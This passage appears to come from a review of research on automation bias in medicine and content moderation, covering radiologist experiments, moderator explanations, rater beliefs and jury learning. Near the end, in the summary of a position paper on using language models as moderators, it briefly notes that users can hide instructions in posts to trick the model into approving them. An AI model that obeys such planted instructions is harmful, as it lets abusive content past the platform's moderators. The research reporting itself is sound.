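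Unlike the physicians with the heart sounds, most of these participants knew the AI was making errors. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who had used the AI said they had noticed errors, and their average estimate of its error rate was about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. But users can know how often an AI is wrong without knowing which answers to reject. In the first experiment, the students who received no accuracy information estimated the error rate better than those who did, but followed the wrong advice most often.

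Participants also kept making the AI's mistake after it was turned off. In the third experiment, those who had used it without a warning were still wrong 24% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had never used it. A doctor who picks up a system's bias in this way would be a poor check on it later. Participants who had been warned were wrong 15% of the time. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection, because this group did not do significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. This conclusion is tentative, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

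The warnings did not make people reject good advice, but most of the other images were so easy that almost nobody got them wrong. Other studies also give little reason to rely on warnings. The raters in the DeepMind fact-checking experiment had read several warnings but still followed the AI's mistakes, and in Skitka's flight task the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference.

### Experience as protection

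Experienced doctors have more knowledge to help them recognise wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how far this protects them. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on the standard scale that guides a patient's further care. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

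| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced readers got about two right on average and the very experienced about five. The very experienced readers were also at least as accurate as the others when the suggestion was right. This suggests they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more reluctant to take any.

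The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category. They may have worried more about missing a cancer than about ordering a needless test, and so already leaned towards higher categories, but the study did not measure how they weighed the two errors.

The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out, so nobody can calculate how often a wrong suggestion led them to abandon a correct judgment. Some would have chosen the wrong category anyway, but that is unlikely to explain a fall from 80% to 20% unless the 12 mammograms were much harder than the rest. The very experienced group also had only five members. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns that the figures do not apply directly to clinical practice because the AI was simulated.

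The problem is not new, and it also affects experienced doctors. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites 2004 research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule between 33% and 48% of wrong computer advice on mammograms. A more recent eye-tracking study suggests one reason. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, and readers spent less time looking at those cancers. This looks like the weak form of automation bias, in which people never examine the contrary evidence. But if the missed cancers were also fainter, the AI did not cause all of the drop.

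The more experienced pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied less on the AI. The predicted difference in reliance between people with more than 15 years of experience and those with less than five is about 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1, although only two participants were in the second group. Relying less on AI is not necessarily safer, since it can also mean ignoring good advice, as the national security forecasters did. The pathologists' confidence didn't protect them either. It rose when they had the AI, and those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on the AI more.

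A chatbot's advice may be harder to resist than a category on a screen, because fluent, confident text can make a weak answer seem well founded. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but found no direct test of it. In *Trust or Verify*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomised trial to measure how physicians trained in AI respond to mistakes by ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* explains that the trial compares doctors who receive some erroneous recommendations with doctors who receive only error-free ones. Both groups diagnose the same cases and only the quality of the advice differs, which avoids a weakness of the mammography study.

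In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model made less experienced physicians more accurate at diagnosing rare blood disorders but did not help specialists. Biased answers greatly reduced the gains. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which trainees and non-specialists were more likely than others to agree with wrong advice. The doctors who gain most from an AI may therefore also be the least able to spot its mistakes. In the blood disorder study, limiting the tool to specialists would have removed the benefit along with the risk.

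## Content moderators: how a toxicity prediction is shown

On a large social media platform, software selects which posts a moderator sees, as well as giving advice about them. A doctor using a diagnostic AI, by contrast, sees the patient's case whatever the AI advises.

### From a score to a moderator's screen

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, describe how platforms usually moderate posts. Automatic systems check posts against the platform's policy, and the platform immediately removes those flagged with high confidence. Trained reviewers check other suspected violations, including posts that users report, and handle appeals from people who think the system was wrong.

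In its simplest form, this arrangement has two cut-offs. The software removes posts that score above the upper one, leaves up posts that score below the lower one, and puts the rest in a queue for people. The best places for the cut-offs depend on the costs of errors, like the moderator's own decision threshold. Let p again be the probability that a post breaks the rules, and let c_review be the cost of having a person look at it. If reviewers are always right, automatic removal is cheaper than review when (1 − p) × c_wrong < c_review, and leaving the post up is cheaper when p × c_miss < c_review. People should therefore see the posts for which

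c_review / c_miss < p < 1 − c_review / c_wrong.

If a missed violation is 10 times as bad as having to review a post, and a wrongful removal is 20 times as bad, people should review posts that score between 0.10 and 0.95. Reviews are less useful when reviewers make mistakes, so the range should then be narrower.

The table applies these cut-offs to 10,000 invented posts with calibrated scores.

| Score | Posts | Violations among them | What happens |
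|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9,000 | 180 | Stay up without review |
| 0.30 | 600 | 180 | Go to a moderator |
| 0.60 | 250 | 150 | Go to a moderator |
| 0.96 | 150 | 144 | Come down without review |

Moderators see 850 of the posts. Even if they judge every one correctly, 180 violations stay up and 6 harmless posts come down, unless a user reports or appeals them. If the company raises the lower cut-off to 0.50 to save labour, the queue shrinks to 250 posts and missed violations double to 360. A better interface for moderators can't prevent any of these errors, which occur in posts outside the queue.

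The cut-offs also work only if a score means the same thing everywhere. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and applied it to Reddit comments. Even with a cut-off of 0.93, only 58% of the Reddit comments it flagged were toxic, so automatic removal would have taken down about two harmless comments for every three toxic ones. When the researchers let a version of the model report comments in a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to turn it off because of the false alarms.

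A platform can instead train a second model to predict when the first is wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for large language models that judge posts, in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Their second model uses signals such as the probability the language model assigned to its answer and the confidence it reported. The language model can also answer that the evidence is insufficient or that the policy doesn't cover the case. The researchers propose sending posts with insufficient evidence to senior reviewers and using posts the policy doesn't cover to improve it.

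Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a review on the reviewer's hourly pay, and the cost of an error on the business lost when customers leave. By these estimates a review cost about 64% as much as an error, so by the reasoning above it would be worthwhile only if the model was more than 64% likely to be wrong. Their cut-off was close to 50%, probably because their formula gives extra weight to catching errors, by counting a missed error as a cost and a caught error as a saving. If the cost of an error also included the harm to victims of harassment, many more posts would go to human reviewers.

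Calabrese and colleagues point out that platforms publish figures on the violations they detect but not on how their moderators perform. The evidence about what to show moderators therefore comes from experiments.

### Highlighted words

Toxicity predictions are commonly explained by highlighting the words that contributed most to them. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested whether highlights help people notice a classifier's mistakes. They gave 480 crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, 48 comments each from Wikipedia discussion pages. Participants predicted whether a small minority, a larger minority, a majority or a large majority of people would call each comment toxic. The researchers had determined the right answers by asking 54 other crowdworkers about each comment.

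The experiment deliberately included many comments that the model had misjudged, so the model was right only 37.5% of the time. If the model had been accurate, highlights could have improved results merely by persuading people to agree with it. Here, people could benefit from highlights only by using them to tell good predictions from bad ones.

| What people saw | Right answers | Agreement with the model | Toxicity put too low | Toxicity put too high | Seconds per comment |
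|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |

Highlights did not make people significantly more accurate or change how often they agreed with the model. Showing people the prediction raised their agreement with the model by about ten points without a significant loss of accuracy. This is possible because people choosing among four answers can swap one wrong answer for another. Adding highlights to the prediction saved about two seconds per comment.

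When participants saw highlights without a prediction, their overall accuracy was similar, but they underestimated the toxicity of more comments and overestimated that of fewer. This may be because the model tended to highlight nothing in comments it rated as harmless, so a toxic comment with no highlights may have looked safe. These highlights would therefore be worse for a platform whose main aim is to catch harassment.

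The quality of the highlighting seemed to matter little. In another condition, Carton and colleagues highlighted words from a fixed list of toxic terms, regardless of context. People who saw these highlights along with the prediction did about as well (51.8%) as those who saw the model's own highlights.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an analysis of harmful-content detection, suggests why highlights are a poor guide to false alarms. When its classifier flagged a harmless comment, the explanation sometimes highlighted a single swear word or political term that was not toxic in context. The highlight shows the moderator which word triggered the flag, but she still has to read the thread to learn whether the comment was a joke.

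### Written explanations of implied prejudice

Some posts convey a stereotype without using any offensive words, so there is no obvious word to highlight. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations written in plain sentences. For a toxic post, the explanation named the group the post targeted and stated the stereotype it implied. For a harmless post, it gave a reason the post was acceptable, for example that the writer was swearing without expressing prejudice.

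The researchers asked 454 crowdworkers to moderate the same 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten looked toxic but were harmless. Some participants saw no explanations, some saw explanations written by the researchers, and others saw explanations written by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers' explanations were always right.

| Posts | GPT-3.5's explanations that were right | People's accuracy with GPT-3.5's explanations | People's accuracy with the researchers' explanations |
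|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Harmless but toxic-looking | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| All | 83.3% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on subtly toxic posts, 7.7 on harmless posts that looked toxic, and 4.7 overall, compared with no explanation. Even when shown a correct explanation, people judged more than a third of the subtly toxic posts acceptable. They may have found the explanation unconvincing or disagreed with the researchers about what counts as toxic.

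It is unclear whether GPT-3.5's explanations helped people judge subtly toxic posts. The paper's abstract reports a 2.4-point gain in accuracy. But in the paper's table, people who saw these explanations were 7.7 points less accurate than people who saw the researchers' explanations, which would make the GPT-3.5 group slightly less accurate than people who saw no explanations.

Wrong explanations could make people's judgments less accurate. GPT-3.5 described one subtly toxic post as harmless, and only 39.8% of the people who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation. A correct explanation could help just as much. Without one, 60.3% of participants failed to flag a post that stereotyped transgender people, and GPT-3.5's explanation raised the share who judged it correctly by 20.5 points. Zhang and colleagues chose these two posts as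 illustrations, and the average effects were much smaller.

Explanations also slowed people down, from a median of 10.6 seconds per post to about 15. Zhang and colleagues wanted people to think harder, so they regard some delay as acceptable. But spending more time on a post is not enough if people have nothing useful to think about. Participants who saw only the name of the targeted group also took about four seconds longer, but they did not become more accurate. More of them found the work mentally demanding (56%, compared with 41% of those who read full explanations).

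### Explanations tied to the policy

Crowdworkers have to learn a platform's rules during the experiment, whereas working moderators may already know them by heart. Calabrese and colleagues studied 25 moderators employed by Snapchat, none of them new hires. Each judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with a generic explanation and 800 with a structured one. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions and which posts appeared in each.

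A generic explanation showed the paragraph of the policy that the post supposedly broke. A structured explanation marked the relevant parts of the post and linked them to the policy. In a post comparing immigrants to parasites, for example, it would label "immigrants" as the target and a protected group, and the rest as a dehumanising comparison. Unlike the highlights in Carton and colleagues' experiment, these labels were claims about the post that a moderator could check against the policy.

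Generic explanations made no difference to speed. Structured ones saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average 18.14 seconds. For a moderator who reviews 1,000 posts, that is about 22 minutes out of five hours. Nine moderators became significantly faster, thirteen showed no clear change and three became slower. Those three had all started the experiment with the structured explanations, so they may still have been getting used to posts unlike those they normally review.

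The moderators' own accounts match the timings. 8% said they consistently took the generic explanations into account, while 80% looked at them only when in doubt and 12% ignored them. 60% said they consistently used the structured explanations, and 84% preferred them to the alternatives.

Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, but overall accuracy was a weak test. The researchers made 90% of the posts violations to resemble the moderators' usual queue, so someone who called every post a violation would have scored 90%. The most accurate moderator scored 92% without explanations. The study also measured accuracy against crowdworkers' labels, although platforms normally treat their moderators' judgments as the standard.

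In each set, 10% of the posts were harmless but came with an explanation of why they supposedly broke the rules, and another 10% were violations with the wrong explanation. Calabrese and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on these posts either. This is some evidence that experienced moderators can use explanations to work faster without accepting the wrong ones.

The result depends on better explanations than software could yet produce. People wrote the explanations used in the study, because the best published model for producing structured ones achieved an F1 score of only 53% (F1 combines how much of a model's output is correct with how much of the correct output it finds). Some moderators complained about errors even though 80% of the explanations were right. If moderators have to check every label because half are wrong, they could easily lose the 1.34 seconds they would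 otherwise save.

### A hint about what a reviewer may have missed

Explanations of this kind give reasons for a judgment that a post breaks the rules. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to look for evidence overlooked in an existing judgment.

Suppose earlier reviewers have labelled a chatbot's answer harmless, and a wider group would disagree with such labels 15% of the time. The best guess is still "harmless". If the answer also condones violence, and the wider group disagrees with the label in 70% of cases like that, the best guess changes to "toxic". A swear word that the earlier reviewers had already taken into account would not change it. The researchers rewarded their model for pointing out features like the first and not the second. They measured a feature's value as

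best possible accuracy with the label and the feature − best possible accuracy with the label alone.

In a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is published beforehand), 232 online participants judged whether the last reply in each of 28 conversations with a chatbot was toxic. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of a large and varied group of annotators. For every conversation, participants saw the label given by one demographic group of these annotators. Each participant judged seven conversations with each kind of help.

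| Help in addition to the group's label | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0% to 53.9% |
| Features that predict toxicity, chosen without regard to the label | 48.0% | 44.0% to 51.9% |
| An AI's verdict, "toxic" or "not toxic" | 48.2% | 43.8% to 52.3% |
| A hint about what the label may have missed | 60.9% | 56.7% to 65.1% |

The hint was the only kind of help that improved accuracy. It named a feature, such as promoting violence or offering a safe alternative, with a short excerpt and one sentence of explanation. Like the quotations in the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, the excerpt gave people something to check for themselves. The AI's bare verdict came with neither an excerpt nor an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from choosing overlooked evidence and how much from presenting it readably.

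The low scores are also puzzling. In the researchers' data, the group's label matched the majority view about 85% of the time. Guo and colleagues describe the conversations as randomly sampled, and if the sample was typical, people who copied the label every time would have scored far higher than those who had the best hint. Many participants may have overridden good human advice, or the conversations may have been harder than average. The comparison between the four kinds of help is still valid, because the same people used all of them and the order made little difference. But it's weak evidence that such hints would help reviewers who were already doing well, and chatbot conversations may differ from the posts in a moderator's queue.

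### Rules for when the model may act alone

With all these designs, a person has to look at one post at a time, which is impractical for a forum with a few volunteers and thousands of comments. Lai and colleagues tested an alternative they call conditional delegation, in which people decide in advance when to trust the model, based on what a comment contains. The fact-checking experiments divided work in a similar way, but by confidence.

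Many Reddit moderators already write rules for a program called AutoModerator, such as a rule that reports every comment containing a certain word. Under conditional delegation, the system reports a comment only if it contains the word and the model also predicts that it is toxic. If a word appears in 100 comments, 60 of them toxic, the ordinary rule reports all 100 and is right 60% of the time. If the model predicts that 55 of those comments are toxic and is right about 50, the combined rule is right 91% of the time (50/55), but it misses ten toxic comments that the ordinary rule catches.

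The experiment had 240 crowdworkers, but the researchers excluded six for poor answers to trial questions. Participants searched a collection of comments for words, looked at the results and submitted at least ten rules. Some wrote ordinary rules without a model, while others wrote rules for delegation and could see the model's predictions. Some of the second group also saw highlighted words, with or without a list of the words that most often influenced the model. Half the participants worked with Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and half with Reddit comments.

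The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. On Wikipedia, delegation was more precise than either the model alone or people's ordinary rules, so it achieved complementarity. On Reddit, it was more precise than the model alone but no more precise than people's ordinary rules.

Participants could make good use of the model's strengths. On Wikipedia, delegating the word "you" to the model was worthwhile because it could often distinguish personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word. A simple rule that reported every comment containing "you" would be useless.

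The list of influential words helped people write rules faster but sometimes misled them. One common swear word was a reliable sign of toxicity on Wikipedia but not on Reddit, where people also used it in harmless comments. More than half of the Reddit participants who could see the model's predictions chose it anyway, but it was not among the ten most popular choices of those who wrote rules without the model. With the list, the Reddit rules taken together were less precise than ordinary rules. Lai and colleagues suggest that participants took words from the list as hints without examining them carefully enough, which would be a form of automation bias. Such a mistake does more damage than one bad decision about a post, because the system repeats it every time the word appears.

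Precision also doesn't count the toxic comments that no rule covers. The researchers assumed that volunteer forum moderators can tolerate these because their time is limited. A platform that has to find every threat would need people or another system to review the comments that the rules don't cover.

### Crowdworkers and working moderators

The five experiments did not all measure the same things.

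| Study | Participants | Speed | Accuracy | Reliance on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues | 480 crowdworkers | Yes | Yes | Agreement with the model |
| Zhang and colleagues | 454 crowdworkers | Yes | Yes | Partly, through an example of a wrong explanation |
| Calabrese and colleagues | 25 working moderators | Yes | Yes | Partly, through accuracy when explanations were wrong |
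| Guo and colleagues | 232 online participants | No | Yes | No |
| Lai and colleagues | 240 crowdworkers | Yes, for writing rules | Yes, as precision | No |

Only 25 of the more than 1,400 participants worked as moderators. Unlike the medical studies, none of these studies counted how often people abandoned a correct first answer to follow wrong advice, so none measured automation bias directly.

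Explanations may have slowed people down in one study and sped them up in another because the participants differed. Zhang and colleagues' crowdworkers were learning to notice stereotypes they might otherwise have missed. The Snapchat moderators already knew the policy, and structured labels could help them find the relevant words sooner. A platform with many new staff might therefore gain accuracy from written explanations, but new staff also seem to be the most easily misled when an explanation is wrong.

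## Content moderation: how values decide contested posts

Most of the moderation experiments counted an answer as correct if it matched the judgement of a group of raters. That is a reasonable test for a post that almost everyone would call a threat, but a different group of raters might have judged a contested post the opposite way. Values can enter the decision through these raters, the people who write the policy, the reviewer who applies it and the users who judge the result.

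### Two meanings of a score

A score of 0.6 can mean a 60% chance that a post breaks a rule. Suppose a platform bans users from publishing other people's home addresses, and its software can't determine whether the address in a post is a home or a shop. A moderator can look up the address to find out whether the post breaks the rule.

A score of 0.6 can also mean that 60% of raters would object to the post. Further investigation may not resolve the disagreement, because raters can agree about what the post means and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. In that case, there is no single correct answer. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a platform can decide by such a score alone only if it always wants to side with the majority of raters. It may instead want to give some raters more weight, such as transgender raters when a post mocks transgender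 people.

Suppose 80% of people in group A and 30% of people in group B call a post toxic. If a is the share of the panel that comes from group A, the expected score is

score = 0.80 × a + 0.30 × (1 − a).

A panel with half its raters from group A gives the post a score of 0.55, and a panel with 20% from group A gives it 0.40. If the platform removes posts that score above 0.50, it removes the post under the first panel and keeps it under the second, although no rater has changed their mind. The post is removed whenever group A makes up more than 40% of the panel.

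The platform could also reverse the decision by moving the threshold. A threshold on the probability of a violation reflects how bad each kind of error is, whereas a threshold on the share of raters who object determines how many must object before a post comes down. A threshold of 0.50 is majority rule, while one of 0.35 would remove this post with either panel and let a large minority take posts down.

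People often disagree in this way. Gordon and colleagues used a collection of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people. Two people who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether it was toxic at all. Gordon and colleagues also cite research in which a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 on the usual test, which ignored raters who disagreed with the majority, but only 0.73 on a test that properly counted them. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

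### The raters' beliefs

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tested whether raters' beliefs predict what they call toxic. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swear words but attacked nobody. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs.

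For the five anti-Black posts, the strongest predictor was the rater's score on a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. People who scored higher rated the posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). People who believed that hate speech does serious harm gave higher ratings (0.53), while those who thought even offensive speech should be unrestricted gave lower ones (−0.47). The raters' own race mattered less. Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (an average of 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they thought the posts were.

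The correlation with racist beliefs is partly built into the questions. One of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism was not a big deal, which is close to an opinion the scale measures, so people who hold that opinion would naturally not rate the post as racist. This overlap also makes the result matter to platforms, because a rater who sincerely holds the belief a post expresses is unlikely to label it a violation, however carefully she reads it.

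A second study, in which 173 raters judged 571 posts and each post received six ratings, was closer to the way companies collect labels. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, and those who saw more harm in hate speech rated the posts as more racist.

Sap and colleagues also found that more conservative raters, and those with more racist beliefs, were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A model trained on their labels could therefore miss attacks on Black users and flag harmless posts by Black users. The researchers found signs of this in Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity detector, whose scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs. If a platform uses such scores to decide which posts its moderators see, the raters' beliefs affect decisions before any moderator is involved.

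### What a written policy can settle

A policy can settle some disagreements in advance. Suppose a gay user jokingly calls himself by a word that others use as a slur. The post breaks a policy that bans the word, but not one that bans only attacks on other people. Under either policy, two moderators who disagree about the joke can agree on whether it breaks the rule. The people who write the policy have to settle the disagreement instead, and their values decide the outcome where the wording is clear.

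When the wording does not separate two cases, moderators have to look for other reasons to choose between them. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, gave 1,854 people a hate speech policy based on that of X (formerly Twitter) and asked them to choose, from pairs of invented posts, the one more likely to break it. They took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, which removed the most obvious difference between them.

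Six AI models that write out their reasoning before answering did the same task, and their reasoning was 51% to 306% longer when the slurs matched. Summaries of one model's reasoning showed that in these cases it more often mentioned secondary facts, such as a post's replies and number of likes. Deciding whether these facts should count is a value judgement, which falls to the reviewer when the policy doesn't cover them.

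Davidson suggests that platforms could use the length of a model's reasoning to find difficult posts for human review, though this wouldn't settle what the reviewers should value. Reasoning length would identify difficult kinds of post better than difficult individual posts. When Davidson grouped the pairs by the slurs they contained, the correlation between the average time people took and the average length of a model's reasoning was 0.85 to 0.93, depending on the model. For individual decisions, it was only 0.15 to 0.19.

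### Reviewers in the field and in an experiment

Evidence from real workplaces suggests that moderators' beliefs affect their decisions, but it can't separate those beliefs from everything else in the job. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study by Roberts and colleagues in which moderators struggled to stay neutral. Vague policies, work pressure and personal beliefs all affected their views, and they tended to judge users more harshly for writing bluntly or in everyday speech. The paper also cites work by Seering and colleagues, which found that Reddit moderators who dealt with conflicts between users tended to reinforce the community's dominant values.

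Removal rates are weaker evidence. Li and colleagues cite research finding that platforms were more likely to remove posts by political conservatives, transgender users and Black users. Moderators' prejudices could produce this pattern, but so could differences in what people post, how often others report their posts, or how the software selects posts for review.

Li and colleagues' own experiment had more control over the cases but tested the influence of power rather than personal beliefs. Fifty participants read real disputes between customers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review platform, and rated which side they supported. The disputes contained different signs of power, such as a threat of punishment or an offer of compensation. People who judged without help showed five biases in favour of the more powerful side.

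A separate group also saw suggestions that the researchers had written using real moderators' judgements but presented as coming from an AI. The suggestions weakened most of the biases but strengthened one and introduced another. Only 50 people were split between the two groups, so the effect on any single bias is uncertain.

The experiment shows that signs of power can influence people's judgement of who is right. It did not test whether, for example, a moderator who cares strongly about free speech leaves up more posts than a colleague who does not. Sap and colleagues' results make this likely, but their participants gave personal opinions and had no policy to apply. A direct test would measure working moderators' beliefs, give them all the same posts and policy, and compare their decisions.

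### Users who disagree with the moderators

Even when moderators apply a policy consistently, users may want a different result. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared decisions about ten real comments from the news site AOL, which included personal attacks, hate speech and private information about other people. OpenWeb, the company that moderates the site's comments, used an AI system that relies on Perspective and other tools to decide whether to publish each comment immediately or hold it for approval. A professional moderator then made the final decision. OpenWeb later asked 863 registered users what should have happened.

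The professionals published five of the ten comments, the AI initially published seven, and users chose to publish in 66% of their decisions. Users agreed with the AI 65% of the time and with the professionals 54%. Users and the AI both published most comments, so they would have agreed about 56% of the time by chance, compared with 50% for users and professionals. The AI's task was also different, because a moderator would check the comments it published. The higher agreement therefore does not mean that the AI's decisions reflected the community's values.

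In 38% of decisions to publish, users said the comment was not toxic. In another 35%, they accepted that it was uncivil but thought this did not justify removal, and in 8% they appealed to free speech. Many users therefore saw the same problem in a comment that the professionals might have seen, but wanted a higher threshold for removing it.

Age, gender, education, ethnicity and activity on the site did very little to explain whether users sided with the AI or the professionals. OpenWeb did not ask about beliefs, which predicted ratings better than race did in Sap and colleagues' study. The comparison also used only two comments of each type, and users read them without the surrounding discussion. Some users may have voted to keep private information online because they did not recognise it as private.

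People who dislike a decision may still accept it if they respect whoever made it. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) used an experiment with 93 American Facebook users to measure how much this matters. The researchers chose nine real posts that had divided an earlier group of users. Each participant saw four decisions to remove a post or leave it up. The researchers randomly chose the outcomes and matched each decision with a different decision-maker: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users.

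Participants gave their own opinion of each post and answered five questions about the decision-maker, such as whether it could be trusted and whether Facebook should keep using it. The researchers added up these five answers to measure perceived legitimacy, meaning how far people accept an authority's right to decide. The highest possible total was 20 points above the lowest.

Decision-makers' scores differed by about 7.4 points between the two ends of a five-point scale of participants' agreement with the outcome. The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm, which was the largest difference between decision-makers. It also scored 1.7 points higher than the jury, but not significantly higher than the contractor. Replacing an algorithm with experts therefore had about the same effect as moving a participant one step up the agreement scale.

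The benefit of experts was similar whether or not people liked the decision. An expert panel could make an unwelcome decision somewhat more acceptable, but not nearly enough to make up for strong disagreement. One of the five questions asked whether participants were satisfied with how the decision-maker had handled the case, so the measure partly reflects agreement with the decision. However, the results were consistent when the researchers analysed each question separately.

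The comparison might give different results on a real platform, because the researchers deliberately chose divisive posts and participants read only a short description of each decision-maker. Someone who had served on a jury, or won an appeal to an expert panel, might care more about the process.

Participants also distinguished between impartiality and trustworthiness. About half chose the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, but about a third chose it as the least trustworthy, often because they thought it lacked human understanding. Many of those who distrusted juries thought jurors would apply their own beliefs. If a platform hands decisions to representative users, other users may therefore regard those representatives as biased.

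### Choosing whose judgements count

Gordon and colleagues propose jury learning, which makes the choice of raters explicit. The system predicts how each rater would judge a new comment, whereas an ordinary classifier learns from the combined ratings of whoever labeled the data. The operator then decides who sits on an imaginary jury, and might ask for six women and six men, or give extra seats to Black raters when a comment is about race.

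The system then draws 100 juries that fit the description. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages. Ratings run from 0 to 4, and a comment counts as toxic if the median is 1 or more.

Juries are useful only if the system can predict individual opinions. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. For Black raters, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the raters' demographic groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. Members of a group often disagree, so six women on a jury may rate the same post differently.

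The researchers surveyed 18 volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit about what juries they would choose for an imaginary platform, and analysed the juries that 16 of them designed. The people who had rated the original comments were 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as large a share of non-white members, and ten of the 16 said they had prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted.

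On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. Reversals were more common for divisive comments, as the example with groups A and B would suggest. But the 13.6% overstates the effect of the choice of jurors. Jury learning also predicts ratings more accurately than the ordinary classifier when the raters stay the same, so some decisions probably changed for that reason. Using jury learning to compare the moderators' juries with a jury that matched the original raters would isolate the effect of the jurors.

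The operator's values prevail under jury learning because the operator chooses the jurors. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could leave out a group that the decision affects, or choose racist jurors and get a racist classifier. They also warn that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its decisions. The jurors have little say, since they never see the comment and cannot discuss it or object to a prediction of what they would think.

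Users could contest the choice of jurors if the platform published it, as Gordon and colleagues recommend. They also recommend a public version of the tool in which anyone can try other juries. Their system can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. In the earlier example, a jury of 12 with four members from group A gives an expected score of 0.47, and one with five gives 0.51. A user whose post was removed could show that the decision depended on a single seat and ask the platform to justify who fills it. However, nothing in the system requires a platform to publish its jury or respond to such a challenge.

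### Giving the policy to a language model

A platform can also write its policy in ordinary language and prompt a language model to apply it to each post. Models built for this purpose include Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. This lets a platform change a rule by editing a sentence, without collecting new labels and training a new classifier. In principle, it would also give the people who write the policy more influence and the raters less.

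Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a prompt gives a community less control than it seems to. One reason is that models prioritize their developer's instructions over those of the platform using them. For example, if a forum for abuse survivors allows members to describe their abuse in detail, the model may still flag those posts if the developer's instructions treat them as harmful. Users can also hide instructions in a post to trick the model into approving it.

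Another objection is that letting a model decide difficult cases gives volunteer moderators less reason to argue about them. Moderators learn what members find acceptable through these arguments, and they revise the rules as a result. If they argue less, they may lose touch with how the rules work. They might also rewrite the rules in terms that the model handles well, which would change the community's norms to suit the model. Moderators may also want to keep the model's prompt secret so that the rules are harder to evade, in which case members can't see the rules that the model applies to them.

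Neumann and colleagues also object that a model cannot take responsibility for a decision. They conclude that models should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation, and that users should be able to appeal.

These arguments come from a short position paper that reports no new experiment, and some are stronger than others. Better models may follow instructions more reliably, which would weaken the technical objection. The point about responsibility would remain, but it applies to the platform more than to the model. A company that uses a prompt can still answer for the results, publish the prompt and employ people to hear appeals. A published prompt could be easier to contest than a contractor's judgement, because users could run it on their own posts and similar ones to look for inconsistencies.

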